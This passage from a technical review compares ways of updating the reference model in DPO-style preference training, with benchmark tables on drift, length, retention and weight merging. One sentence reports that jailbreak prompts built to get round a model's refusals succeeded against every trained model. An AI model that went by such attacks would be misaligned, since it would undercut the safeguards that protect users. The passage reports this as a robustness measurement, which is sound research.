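| GSM8K | 40 | 55.2 | 78.0 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| MATH | 31 | 41.0 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 51.3 | 61.0 | 65.2 | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| GPQA | 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
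| WinoGrande | 4 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Moving the reference makes little difference to the overall average. Across twelve comparisons with a frozen reference, including those for IPO and KTO, the differences range from $-0.84$ to $+0.45$ points, with a mean of 0.02. For scale, the same model's MixEval score varied with a standard deviation of about 0.36 when the questions were redrawn. If TR-DPO drifted further than DPO on Llama 3, as it did on Pythia, the extra drift did not measurably lower this average.

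However, the MixEval average barely reflects changes in MATH, which supplies under 1 percent of the questions. On Instruct, the MATH score falls from 65.2 with DPO to 51.6 with hard updates, which lowers the average by only 0.1 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues make a stronger claim about knowledge, writing that DPO slightly degraded MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores on Base and that the TR-DPO results suggest the method helps mitigate the loss of factual knowledge. But in their table, DPO raised the MMLU score from 66.7 to 69.6. On MMLU-Pro, with 185 questions, the percentages correspond to 64 correct answers before preference training, 63 after DPO and 65 after either form of TR-DPO, so the evidence for mitigation is a difference of two questions.

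The Instruct results are a better test of the claim because training did lower those models' scores on MMLU-Pro. The starting model answered 83 questions correctly, and DPO cut this to 73. Soft updates gave 74 and hard updates 71. All nine trained Instruct models scored below the starting model, and only one of the six with a moving reference did better than its counterpart with a frozen reference.

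Base is a poor starting point for measuring retention. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, rose from 32.8 to 62.3 with DPO and to 66.6 with hard-update TR-DPO. One pass over 61,135 comparisons is unlikely to have taught the model that much common sense, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained similar instruction formats. A model that learns to answer in the expected form can score higher even if it has forgotten some facts. Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, so its losses are easier to see.

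The mathematics results point in opposite directions. On MATH, a moving reference scored below the frozen one in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by 6.7 points on average, or about two of 31 questions. On GSM8K it scored higher in 9 of 12, by 4.1 points on average, or between one and two of 40 questions. The table shows a large MATH drop for Instruct from DPO to hard updates. Because that drop amounts to only about four questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the free-form answers, it justifies a larger test of mathematics but doesn't establish a loss.

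The moving reference has its strongest results on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Base scored 81.9 before preference training and between 78.1 and 80.0 after training with the three frozen references. Five of the six models trained with a moving reference scored at least 81.9. On Instruct, though, the moving reference beat the frozen one in only two of six comparisons.

The GPQA and WinoGrande scores are uninformative because a fall from 50 to 25 is a difference of one question. The researchers still read the declines on both as a possible sign that preference training gives less priority to factual recall. Their results include no programming scores, although MixEval draws from a pool that includes two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

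The researchers also tested the models against two jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. No method improved resistance, and one of the attacks succeeded every time against every model.

### The settings that fail

The number of times the reference model changes in one pass through the data depends on the update interval, the amount of data and the batch size, which was 128 throughout. The next table gives this number for each hard-update interval. For Pythia 2.8B, it also shows the percentages of comparisons that TR-DPO won and lost against DPO. For Llama 3 Base, it shows length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, where ordinary DPO scored 18.2.

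| Interval $\tau$ | HH refreshes | HH won / lost | TL;DR refreshes | TL;DR won / lost | Llama 3 refreshes | Llama 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | – | – | 29 | 26.4 |
| 32 | – | – | – | – | 14 | 27.7 |
| 64 | 19 | 29.6 / 51.0 | 8 | 30.4 / 59.6 | 7 | 24.3 |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8 / 40.0 | 4 | 36.8 / 49.8 | 3 | 21.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0 / 35.0 | 2 | 42.4 / 44.8 | 1 | 20.3 |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8 / 34.2 | 1 | 47.4 / 42.0 | – | – |
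| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8 / 34.6 | – | – | – | – |

The two models responded in opposite ways to more refreshes. Pythia did best with one or two refreshes, when TR-DPO hardly differs from DPO, and lost clearly on both datasets at $\tau=64$, which gives 19 refreshes on HH and 8 on TL;DR. Llama 3 improved up to 14 refreshes. A refresh count that works for one model and dataset is therefore a poor guide for another. The interval transfers even less well, because the same $\tau$ gives twice as many refreshes on a dataset twice as large. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that large intervals may not suit small datasets and call for rules that adapt to the data.

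Soft updates are just as sensitive. On TL;DR, TR-DPO with $\alpha=0.6$ won 46.6 percent of comparisons and lost 41.2 percent, but with $\alpha=0.8$ it won 19.0 percent and lost 75.4 percent. On Llama 3 Base, $\alpha=0.8$ was the best setting for DPO and IPO. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 made training and text generation unstable, as did hard updates at intervals below 16 steps. The paper's tables omit the unstable runs.

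KTO was the least tolerant of reference updates. On HH, TR-KTO won more comparisons than it lost at only 3 of 13 settings. It won 6 percent and lost 86 percent with $\alpha=0.8$, and won 2.6 percent and lost 88 percent with $\tau=64$.

A constraint that is too loose cannot explain all of these failures. TR-KTO also lost 79.0 percent of comparisons with $\tau=1{,}024$, where the reference changes only once, 232 steps before the end. Until then, the run should match ordinary KTO. The run with $\tau=512$ updates the reference at that same step and once earlier, yet it won 40.4 percent of comparisons and lost 33.6 percent. Some of these results may come from individual runs that went wrong, but finding out would require repeating the runs with different random seeds.

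Gorbatovski and colleagues present the sensitivity as an opportunity for tuning and write that their methods consistently outperform the versions with a frozen reference model across a range of configurations. But on TL;DR, TR-DPO won more often than it lost at only 4 of the 12 settings they tried. A developer who can't run a search over $\alpha$ or $\tau$ should not expect the published gains.

### What still holds the policy back

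With soft updates at $\alpha=0.6$, the reference lags the policy by only 0.67 steps and exerts almost no pull. Even if the policy's margin on a pair grows by a full nat per step, which is fast, the pair's weight in the gradient at $\beta=0.05$ is 0.49 instead of 0.5. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big]$$

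and the reference has dropped out of it. Training now widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers at a constant rate, however wide it already is. What limits drift is the learning rate, its decay to zero, and the end of the data after one pass. With these settings, a developer who doubles the number of training steps loosens the constraint as surely as one who lowers $\beta$.

The formula also does not fit the effect of $\beta$ in the experiments. Lower values reduced variety under every method, and the repeated words appeared at the lowest value. But in the approximate gradient, $\beta$ is only a constant factor, which Adam largely cancels, so changing it should have had little effect on soft-update TR-DPO.

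Lag also doesn't predict the Llama 3 scores. Soft updates with $\alpha=0.1$ have a lag of 9 steps, and hard updates every 16 steps have an average lag of 7.5, so the two references should be similarly close to the policy. But the run with soft updates scored 17.2 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below ordinary DPO, while the run with hard updates scored 26.4.

Rounding could explain that gap. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At the published learning rate, Adam can move a weight by roughly 0.00024 over the run, or about twice that spacing. Adding a tenth of that change to the reference weight and rounding would return the old value, so $\alpha=0.1$ could leave most of the reference unchanged. With $\alpha=0.8$, the result would round to the policy's value, and a hard update copies the policy's weights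 exactly.

This guess would explain why TR-DPO roughly tied with DPO on HH at $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3, but not why TR-KTO lost heavily at the same settings. Keeping the reference in 32-bit numbers would be an easy way to check it. Until someone does, results at a small nominal $\alpha$ are weak evidence about how a slowly moving reference behaves.

### Tests by other researchers

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. Its own method, $\varepsilon$-DPO, keeps the reference frozen and adjusts $\beta$ separately for each pair. It estimates how the policy's margin on the pair would change under a slightly different $\beta$, then lowers $\beta$ if a looser penalty would separate the two answers better and raises it if a tighter one would.

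Lee and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on two subsets of HH at four values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. PairRM compared the outputs with the preferred answers in the test data. Both forms of TR-DPO drifted further from the starting model than DPO did, which confirms the original finding on drift. Neither matched the quality of $\varepsilon$-DPO at the same KL. They argue that updates on a fixed schedule loosen the constraint whether or not the policy benefits.

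Their test has limits. They set $\tau=128$, an interval at which TR-DPO only tied with DPO on HH in the original paper, and they did not tune $\alpha$ for the new model. Their written conclusion at equal drift is about $\varepsilon$-DPO, so it does not settle the original paper's central claim that TR-DPO beats ordinary DPO at equal drift. They copied their Llama 3 scores for TR-DPO from the original paper, so those scores add no new evidence.

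*TUR-DPO* (2026) tests a moving reference inside a different variant of DPO, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The reference is an exponential moving average with a coefficient of 0.995 on the old weights. If it updates at every step, its lag is 199 steps, about 300 times the lag at $\alpha=0.6$. Compared with a frozen reference, the moving reference raised the score on GSM8K from 62.4 to 62.8 and on open question answering from 44.7 to 45.1. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.094 to 0.087 on GSM8K and from 0.102 to 0.096 on open question answering. These gains are too small to be strong evidence that the moving reference helps, but it did no visible harm on either task.

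Further replications of TR-DPO may not test the original algorithm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes TR-DPO as mixing a fraction of the policy into the reference once every several steps, which combines the original paper's two update rules in the same way TRL does. A researcher who follows that description and finds no benefit has not tested either of the original rules.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the fixed schedule with a KL threshold. Every 100 steps, training estimates the KL to the current reference from the latest 100 batches and refreshes the reference only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The paper warns that updating too often may hinder convergence, and Pythia's results at $\tau=64$ suggest the same. A KL threshold adapts to different datasets and learning rates better than a step count,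 but like other hard updates, this method does not cap total drift.

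## Replacing the reference between rounds of preference training

Trust-region DPO updates the reference during a run. A developer can instead update it less often, by finishing a round of training, copying the resulting model into the reference, and starting another round. The earlier formula for repeated rounds fits this schedule better than it fits updates every few dozen steps, because each round gives the model at least one pass over the data to approach that round's optimum.

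Developers rarely change only the reference between rounds, so it is hard to tell what caused any gain. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits a fixed dataset into stages, so the data changes too. Iterative DPO also collects fresh answers from the latest policy in each round, and *Mixed Preference Optimization* (Gou and Nguyen, 2024) also switches from DPO to PPO. In contrast, *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains twice on the same data from the same starting model and changes only the reference.

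| Method | Policy starts the new round from | Reference in the new round | Data in the new round | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sDPO | latest model | latest model | next part of a fixed dataset | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | usually latest model | latest or starting model | fresh answers | DPO |
| Mixed Preference Optimization | DPO model | DPO model | fresh answers to harder prompts | PPO |
| Pre-DPO | starting model | first-round model | same pairs | DPO |

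### Splitting a fixed dataset into stages

Stepwise DPO (sDPO) needs no new data. It has four steps:

1. For each available dataset, measure how often the starting model already ranks the preferred answer higher.
2. Put the datasets in order, from the one the model ranks best to the one it ranks worst.
3. Copy the latest model into both the policy and the reference, and run DPO on the next dataset.
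4. Repeat until no datasets remain.

Kim and colleagues tested replacing the reference between rounds on SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, training first on about 12,000 preference pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. With two datasets, the reference changes only once.

They argue that a better-aligned reference sets a higher bar, because DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred answer by more than the reference does. On UltraFeedback, the starting model favoured the *rejected* answer by 38.6 nats on average, and the model from the OpenOrca stage favoured it by 25.1. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that finds both answers in an average pair equally likely has a gradient weight of 0.02 if the starting model is the reference and 0.075 if the OpenOrca model is, which makes the gradient 3.6 times as large. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum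 Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument for updating the reference at each stage when training models that read images.

However, weak gradients may not hinder training much in practice. After the UltraFeedback stage, the policy favoured the preferred answers by 84.35 nats on average, far past break-even. Kim and colleagues interpret this margin as overfitting and warn against using a reference that has already trained on the same pairs.

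The results include a version of sDPO that splits the pooled data at random:

| Training | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.51 | 67.32 | 85.96 | 65.95 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all data at once | 72.67 | 69.62 | 87.16 | 66.00 | 67.90 |
| sDPO, random split | 72.56 | 69.20 | 87.27 | 65.96 | 67.81 |
| sDPO, easier dataset first | 74.31 | 71.33 | 88.08 | 65.39 | 72.45 |

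With a random split, replacing the reference gave no improvement over ordinary DPO. Results improved only when the easier dataset came first, so the gain depends on the order of the data. There was no control using the same order with a frozen reference, so it is unclear whether replacing the reference contributes anything.

ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag and MMLU are the retention tests here. Scores rose on ARC and HellaSwag and fell by 0.6 points on MMLU. Most of the net gain over DPO came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding in which the model writes its own answers, sDPO scored 68.83, DPO 61.02 and the starting model 60.48. Kim and colleagues ran these tests on the final models, not after each stage, and did not track length or diversity.

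### Fresh answers in every round

Iterative DPO replaces the data between rounds:

1. The latest policy writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. A person, a reward model or a program judges them, which gives new preference pairs.
3. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, sometimes pooled with those from earlier rounds.
4. The trained policy writes the answers for the next round. The developer either copies it into the reference or keeps the starting model there.

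Some versions need no judge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes SPIN, which uses human-written answers as the preferred ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones.

Only the last step of iterative DPO concerns the reference, so comparing it with ordinary DPO mostly measures the value of fresh data. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of fresh data from the effect of moving the reference. They trained Gemma 2B on three tasks with equal amounts of preference data and measured how often its answers beat human-written ones. In the two runs with fresh answers, the policy wrote new ones at every training step. Where the reference moved, it was the model that had just written those answers.

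| Task | Fixed pairs, frozen reference | Fresh answers, frozen reference | Fresh answers, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 72.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 |
| Helpfulness | 82.2 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| Harmlessness | 77.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 |

On average, fresh answers added 11.1 points and the moving reference added another 5.3. Nearly all of the harmlessness gain came from the fresh answers, while the moving reference mattered more on summaries. The moving reference also did better on all three tasks with IPO and with a third loss, SLiC. These results are averages over three random seeds, and most of the differences on summaries are well above the variation between seeds.

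Xu and colleagues describe the moving reference as a better trust region. But as they write the algorithm, a reference that changes at every step equals the policy whenever the loss is computed, so it does not constrain the policy. The last two columns therefore compare a frozen reference with almost no reference, over a run of 150 to 625 steps. They also kept $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout, and a frozen reference with a smaller $\beta$ might have reduced the difference.

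A version closer to training in rounds collected answers only twice, at the start and halfway through, and replaced the reference at the same time. It scored 80.2 on summaries and 89.1 on helpfulness, compared with 72.0 and 82.2 for ordinary DPO, but because the data and the reference changed together, their effects can't be separated. In all of these experiments, the reward model that labelled the training pairs also decided the win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have scored well. The comparison covers only the trained tasks and doesn't measure retention. Xu and colleagues also found that frequent reference updates could make training unstable, which they countered by training five sets of adapter weights and merging them.

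*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* compares fixed and updated references for agents that solve mathematics problems by writing code. A fixed reference should reduce forgetting on out-of-domain tasks, while an updated one lets the policy move further and do better on the trained domain. The experiments confirmed the in-domain advantage of updating. Because the final round may not produce the best model, the algorithm returns the model from whichever round does best on a validation set.

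Side effects can also accumulate over rounds that refresh the reference. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked personality traits over repeated rounds of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Traits could grow stronger when each round continued from the latest model and used it as the reference. When each round restarted from the original model and used that as the reference, neither of the two traits tested, "lucky" and misanthropy, grew. The two procedures differ in both the starting weights and the reference, so either difference could be responsible.

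In theory, the rounds may not settle on one policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* considers preferences that form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the reference and the sampled answers both follow the policy, iterative DPO can oscillate indefinitely under some settings.

### Switching from DPO to PPO

Mixed Preference Optimization changes the training algorithm as well:

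1. Train a reward model on human comparisons.
2. Have the starting model write two answers to each prompt, and score both with the reward model.
3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, put the pair in the easy set. Otherwise, put the prompt in the hard set.
4. Run DPO on the easy pairs, with the starting model as the reference.
5. Run PPO on the hard prompts, starting from the DPO model and penalizing the KL divergence from it.

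Gou and Nguyen divide the prompts this way because close pairs are often mislabelled and give DPO little to learn from. On HH, DPO reached a higher reward when trained on 20,000 easy pairs (1.907) than on all 80,000 (1.859). PPO, however, did best with all the prompts.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B and also varied the order of the stages and the reference:

| Training on HH | Reward |
|---|---|
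| Ordinary PPO | 2.513 |
| DPO, then PPO around the DPO model | 2.80 |
| DPO, then PPO around the starting model | 1.915 |
| PPO, then DPO around the PPO model | 2.32 |
| PPO, then DPO around the starting model | 1.88 |

The choice of reference matters here. With the starting model as the reference, the PPO stage ended at almost the same reward as DPO alone on the easy pairs (1.915 against 1.907), as if it had barely trained. A likely reason is that the policy began the stage some distance from its reference, so the penalty pulled it back from the first step. A smaller penalty might also have let it move further, but the table doesn't include such a run. Using the DPO model as the reference for PPO allows the policy to move away from the starting model twice, and Gou and Nguyen do not report how far it moved.

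The same reward model supplied the training signal and the scores in the table, so overoptimization could account for part of the 0.9 gap. Independent judges compared the full method only with ordinary PPO. On HH, GPT-4 preferred the full method's answers in 38.6 percent of cases and PPO's in 22.4 percent, with the rest tied. On 50 helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred the full method in 62.0 percent of verdicts and PPO in 18.7 percent. On 50 harmlessness prompts, 78 percent of the verdicts were ties. Gou and Nguyen did not test retention or diversity, or compare answer lengths.

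### How strongly to hold the policy, and to which model

Liu and colleagues trained models for a single round with different reference policies, which helps explain what a later round could gain from a new reference. When they varied $\beta$, Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 both performed best at values well below the 0.1 used in earlier recipes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters performed best at 0.02.

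Loosening the constraint kept improving Mistral's ranking of answers even after the quality of the answers it wrote had begun to fall. Before DPO, Mistral gave the preferred answer the higher probability on 43.5 percent of held-out pairs. This rose to 49.5 percent at $\beta=0.1$, 60.5 percent at 0.01 and 70.4 percent at 0.005, but the AlpacaEval 2 score had already dropped at 0.005. Developers who judge each round by its accuracy on preference pairs could therefore miss a decline in answer quality.

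DPO also generally made answers longer, because it lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token more than that of any other common token. The drop was larger at smaller $\beta$. Repeated rounds act like a smaller $\beta$, so they may lengthen answers in the same way, which is a reason to record length after every round.

Liu and colleagues tested whether DPO needs a reference by removing it from the loss, which is equivalent to using a reference that gives every answer the same probability. With the best $\beta$ for each method, Mistral scored 12.84 without the reference and 16.25 with it. Its answers without the reference were twice as long as DPO's and 3.6 times as long as the starting model's. In another variant, the reference was the starting model's probability for the answer without the prompt. Even this crude reference prevented most of the excess length, giving answers only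 slightly longer than DPO's, but it scored 13.63, below the ordinary reference.

They then tried stronger models as references. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of $\beta$. On their own, the two stronger references scored 20.55 (Mistral Instruct v0.2) and 34.40 (Llama 3 70B Instruct).

| Model trained | Before DPO | Its own starting model | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
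|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family (Tulu 2 derives from Llama 2), and the much stronger Llama 3 did not help Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the policy. If so, the policy from an earlier round is a safe choice, since it has the same architecture and pretraining. Kim and colleagues similarly found that two other 7-billion-parameter models gained more from an already aligned reference of the same size than from a 70-billion-parameter one.

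With these stronger references, the best $\beta$ was 1.0, at least fifty times the best value when the reference was the model's own starting point. A large $\beta$ is useful when the reference is better than the policy, because it trains the policy to copy the reference's preferences between answers. Mistral's best score, 20.25, was no higher than its reference's, which suggests that the reference also limits how good the policy can become.

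The experiment most relevant to training in rounds used a Mistral model already trained with DPO as the reference for training the original Mistral again. That reference scored 16.24 on AlpacaEval 2, the study's only quality benchmark. The new policy scored 16.75 at $\beta=1$ and between 14.80 and 15.20 at the other four values of $\beta$. A gain of half a point at one value out of five is weak evidence that a second round helps. The study did not measure retention.

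### Training again from the start with a new reference

Pre-DPO makes a full method of that last experiment:

1. Train the starting model on the preference data with DPO, or with SimPO, which needs no reference.
2. Use the trained model as the reference.
3. Return the policy to the starting model and run DPO on the same data.

This design isolates the effect of the reference better than the others do, since the data and the policy's starting weights stay the same. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the weights that DPO gives to pairs. A pair that the policy learned well in the first round starts with a weight above the usual 0.5. At $\beta=0.05$, a pair that gained 40 nats in the first round starts at 0.88, and one that lost 20 nats starts at 0.27. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs the policy has already been able to learn, and less to pairs that conflict with the rest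 or have wrong labels.

The next table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and average answer lengths after the first round and after Pre-DPO.

| Model | First round | First-round score | Pre-DPO score | First-round length | Pre-DPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | DPO | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2,042 | 2,061 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | SimPO | 13.1 | 18.1 | 1,950 | 2,020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | DPO | 36.3 | 39.3 | 2,026 | 2,095 |
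| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | SimPO | 33.8 | 35.0 | 1,797 | 1,846 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | DPO | 24.8 | 27.4 | 1,778 | 1,790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | SimPO | 34.7 | 37.2 | 1,836 | 1,758 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | DPO | 52.2 | 53.3 | 2,270 | 2,322 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SimPO | 51.7 | 54.6 | 2,119 | 2,121 |

The gains are modest but appear in all eight cases, and in seven of the eight on Arena-Hard. Response length hardly changed, whereas the first round of DPO had roughly doubled it on both Base models. Extra computation does not explain the gains either, since two epochs of ordinary DPO scored 11.0 on Llama Base and 35.2 on Llama Instruct, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3.

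A looser constraint is also unlikely to explain the gains on the Base models. The exact solution depends on the reference and not on where the policy starts, so the multiples $1/\beta$ from the two rounds add up. On Llama Base, the best values of $\beta$ were 0.005 for DPO and 0.05 for Pre-DPO, which raises the total from 200 to 220. On Qwen Base, they were 0.005 and 0.2, which raises it from 200 to 205. On Llama Instruct, both were 0.05, which doubles the total from 20 to 40, so loosening could account for some of the gain.

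Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback into halves to test whether the reference needs to be trained on the same pairs as the policy. Kim and colleagues had warned against doing this. On the first half, ordinary DPO scored 11.6, a reference trained on the same half gave 13.9, and one trained on the other half gave 12.9. On the second half, the scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, in the same order. Training the reference on the same pairs seems to help a little, though the differences on the second half are too small to mean much. The warning may apply less to Pre-DPO because its policy starts over, so an overfitted reference affects it only through the weights of the pairs.

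Pre-DPO's two benchmarks both measure how well a model follows instructions. Pan and colleagues did not test diversity or abilities outside the training target.

### Merging earlier policies into the reference

If each round's policy becomes the next reference, errors from one bad round carry over. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) found this unstable for image generators and instead drew the reference at random from all saved checkpoints. In that method, the reference also produces the comparison images, so the choice of reference changes the training data.

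Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, combine the past policies in one reference. Their loop is:

1. Run a round of DPO and save the policy.
2. Have the policy write new answers, and let a reward model turn them into preference pairs.
3. Form a weighted average of all the saved policies' parameters. Freeze the policies and train only the averaging weights, so that the merged model favours the preferred answers.
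4. Use the merged model as the reference for the next round.

The reference is a weighted average of the checkpoints, $\sum_t a_t\theta^{(t)}$, where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the policy after round $t$ and the weights $a_t$ are positive and sum to one. An entropy term favors spreading the weights across checkpoints. Without this term, nearly all the weight went to one checkpoint, and the final win rate was 63.0 percent instead of 68.4 percent.

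Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on the helpfulness part of HH, with $\beta=0.1$ and 10 percent of the labels deliberately reversed. GPT-4.1 nano compared each model's answers with the starting model's on prompts from HH and UltraFeedback.

| Method | Round | Win rate on HH | Win rate on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, latest policy as reference | 1 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
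| | 2 | 61.5 | 57.4 |
| | 3 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Equal average as reference | 2 | 62.4 | 57.0 |
| | 3 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Learned average as reference | 2 | 62.9 | 57.6 |
| | 3 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

The other baselines on HH were sDPO, with a win rate of 61.8 percent, and rDPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, with 65.9 percent. Since rDPO came within 2.5 points of merging, correcting for the noise directly may be nearly as effective.

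The third-round drop in ordinary iterative DPO depends on label noise. With clean labels, its win rate on HH rose every round, from 58.2 to 62.0 to 63.9. With 30 percent of the labels reversed, it peaked at 55.4 in the second round and fell to 53.2 in the third. New labels in each round were therefore not enough to prevent the drop, even though the reversals were random. The learned average still beat ordinary iterative DPO with clean labels, reaching 70.8 in the third round, so it does more than protect against noise. Its advantage shrank to about one point when half the labels were reversed, as expected, since such labels carry no information.

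An average that includes early policies is closer to the starting model than the latest policy is, so it should also limit drift more. Fu and Xue did not measure drift, and they did not run iterative DPO with a frozen reference or with other values of $\beta$. Their results show that the merged reference works better than the latest policy at one setting, but a stronger penalty might have produced some of the same improvement.

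The paper's out-of-domain test, UltraFeedback, only measures how much a judge likes the answers to a different set of prompts. The paper reports no benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or code, and no measure of diversity. The one set of win rates corrected for length also fell, from 28.7 to 23.4, between the second and third rounds of ordinary iterative DPO, so longer answers alone don't explain the decline. In the same round, the drop on UltraFeedback, from 57.4 to 51.1, was more than three times as large as the drop on HH, so a developer who watched only the training domain would have underestimated the damage.

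## WARP: an averaged reference followed by a return towards the start

In WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), the reference is a moving average of the policy as it trains. After training, the developer merges several separately trained policies and moves the result most of the way back to where they began. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind (*WARP*, 2024). Earlier that year, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues had averaged the weights of several reward models to make them harder to exploit (*WARM*, 2024).

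### The algorithm

Each iteration begins with a set of weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, which in the first iteration is the starting model.

1. Make $M$ copies of $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and train each one separately with REINFORCE. Each policy has its own reference, which also begins at $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and takes a soft update after every training step, with $w$ as the policy's share.
2. Merge the $M$ trained policies into one model, $\theta_{\text{merged}}$, by spherical interpolation.
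3. Move the merged model back towards the start of the iteration: $\theta_{\text{init}}\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$.
4. Begin the next iteration from the new $\theta_{\text{init}}$.

The soft updates move the reference forward. The merge changes the direction in which the policy has moved but keeps it about as far from the start. The interpolation in step 3 then pulls the policy back towards the start, much as a reset does in Elastic Reset. Each new iteration also resets the references to $\theta_{\text{init}}$, so they move back with the policy.

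The standard settings were two policies, 9,000 training steps, $\beta=0.1$, $w=0.01$ (written $\mu$ in the paper) and $\eta=0.3$.

### Limiting speed instead of distance

At $w=0.01$, the reference lags the policy by 99 steps. The starting model's share of the reference falls below 1 percent after 459 steps, so for most of a 9,000-step run the penalty does almost nothing to tie the policy directly to the starting model.

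Like the soft updates in trust-region DPO, an averaged reference limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. Its pull acts like drag, with a strength of roughly $\beta$ times the lag. This would explain why, in one of the paper's ablations, halving $w$ to 0.005 had much the same effect as doubling $\beta$ to 0.2. Both changes slowed training and slightly improved the trade-off between reward and KL. Halving $w$ raises $\beta$ times the lag from 9.9 at the standard settings to 19.9, and doubling $\beta$ raises it to 19.8.

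Ramé and colleagues describe the effect as automatic annealing, because the tie to the starting model is strong at first and then loosens. They also suggest that the averaged weights make a better model than the policy itself, so the policy can learn from being pulled towards them. As evidence, they took moving averages of policies trained with a frozen reference and found that the averages matched or beat those policies on reward at a given KL. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit of averaging while keeping the reference fixed, by releasing the average instead of the final policy.

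### Why averaging works from a common start

Two networks trained from different random weights can solve a task equally well with their hidden units in a different order. Averaging their weights then combines units with unrelated functions. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model don't have this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that each unit mostly keeps its function. In the WARP experiments, the full weights of two separately trained policies pointed in almost exactly the same direction in every layer.

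For small changes, a network's output $f$ on a prompt $x$ is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$$

If this held exactly, averaging the weights of two models would average their outputs, and the merged model would take no more compute to run than one of them. Researchers have often observed something close to this, which they call *linear mode connectivity*, where models on the straight line between two fine-tuned models also perform well. The pattern is empirical, and the approximation gets worse as the policies move further from the start.

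### Merging policies without shrinking the change

Let $\delta^1$ and $\delta^2$ be the changes that two training runs made to $\theta_{\text{init}}$, known as *task vectors*, and let $\Omega$ be the angle between them. Spherical interpolation gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{init}}+\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2$$

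where $\lambda=0.5$ treats the two policies equally. The calculation is separate for each of the model's 28 layers.

The task vectors were nearly at right angles, even though the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40 to 80 degrees. Ramé and colleagues suspect the angles differ because each policy in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, while supervised models all imitate the same ones.

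When the task vectors are 90 degrees apart, each coefficient in the formula is 0.71 and the merged change is as long as the originals. An ordinary average uses coefficients of 0.5, which makes the merged change only 0.71 times as long. To see why this matters, suppose two task vectors of length 1 are 87 degrees apart. Each contains a small useful component that both runs learned, and the rest is specific to one run.

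| Model | Shared component | Components peculiar to one run |
|---|---|---|
| Either policy alone | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary average | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Spherical interpolation | 0.31 | 0.95 |

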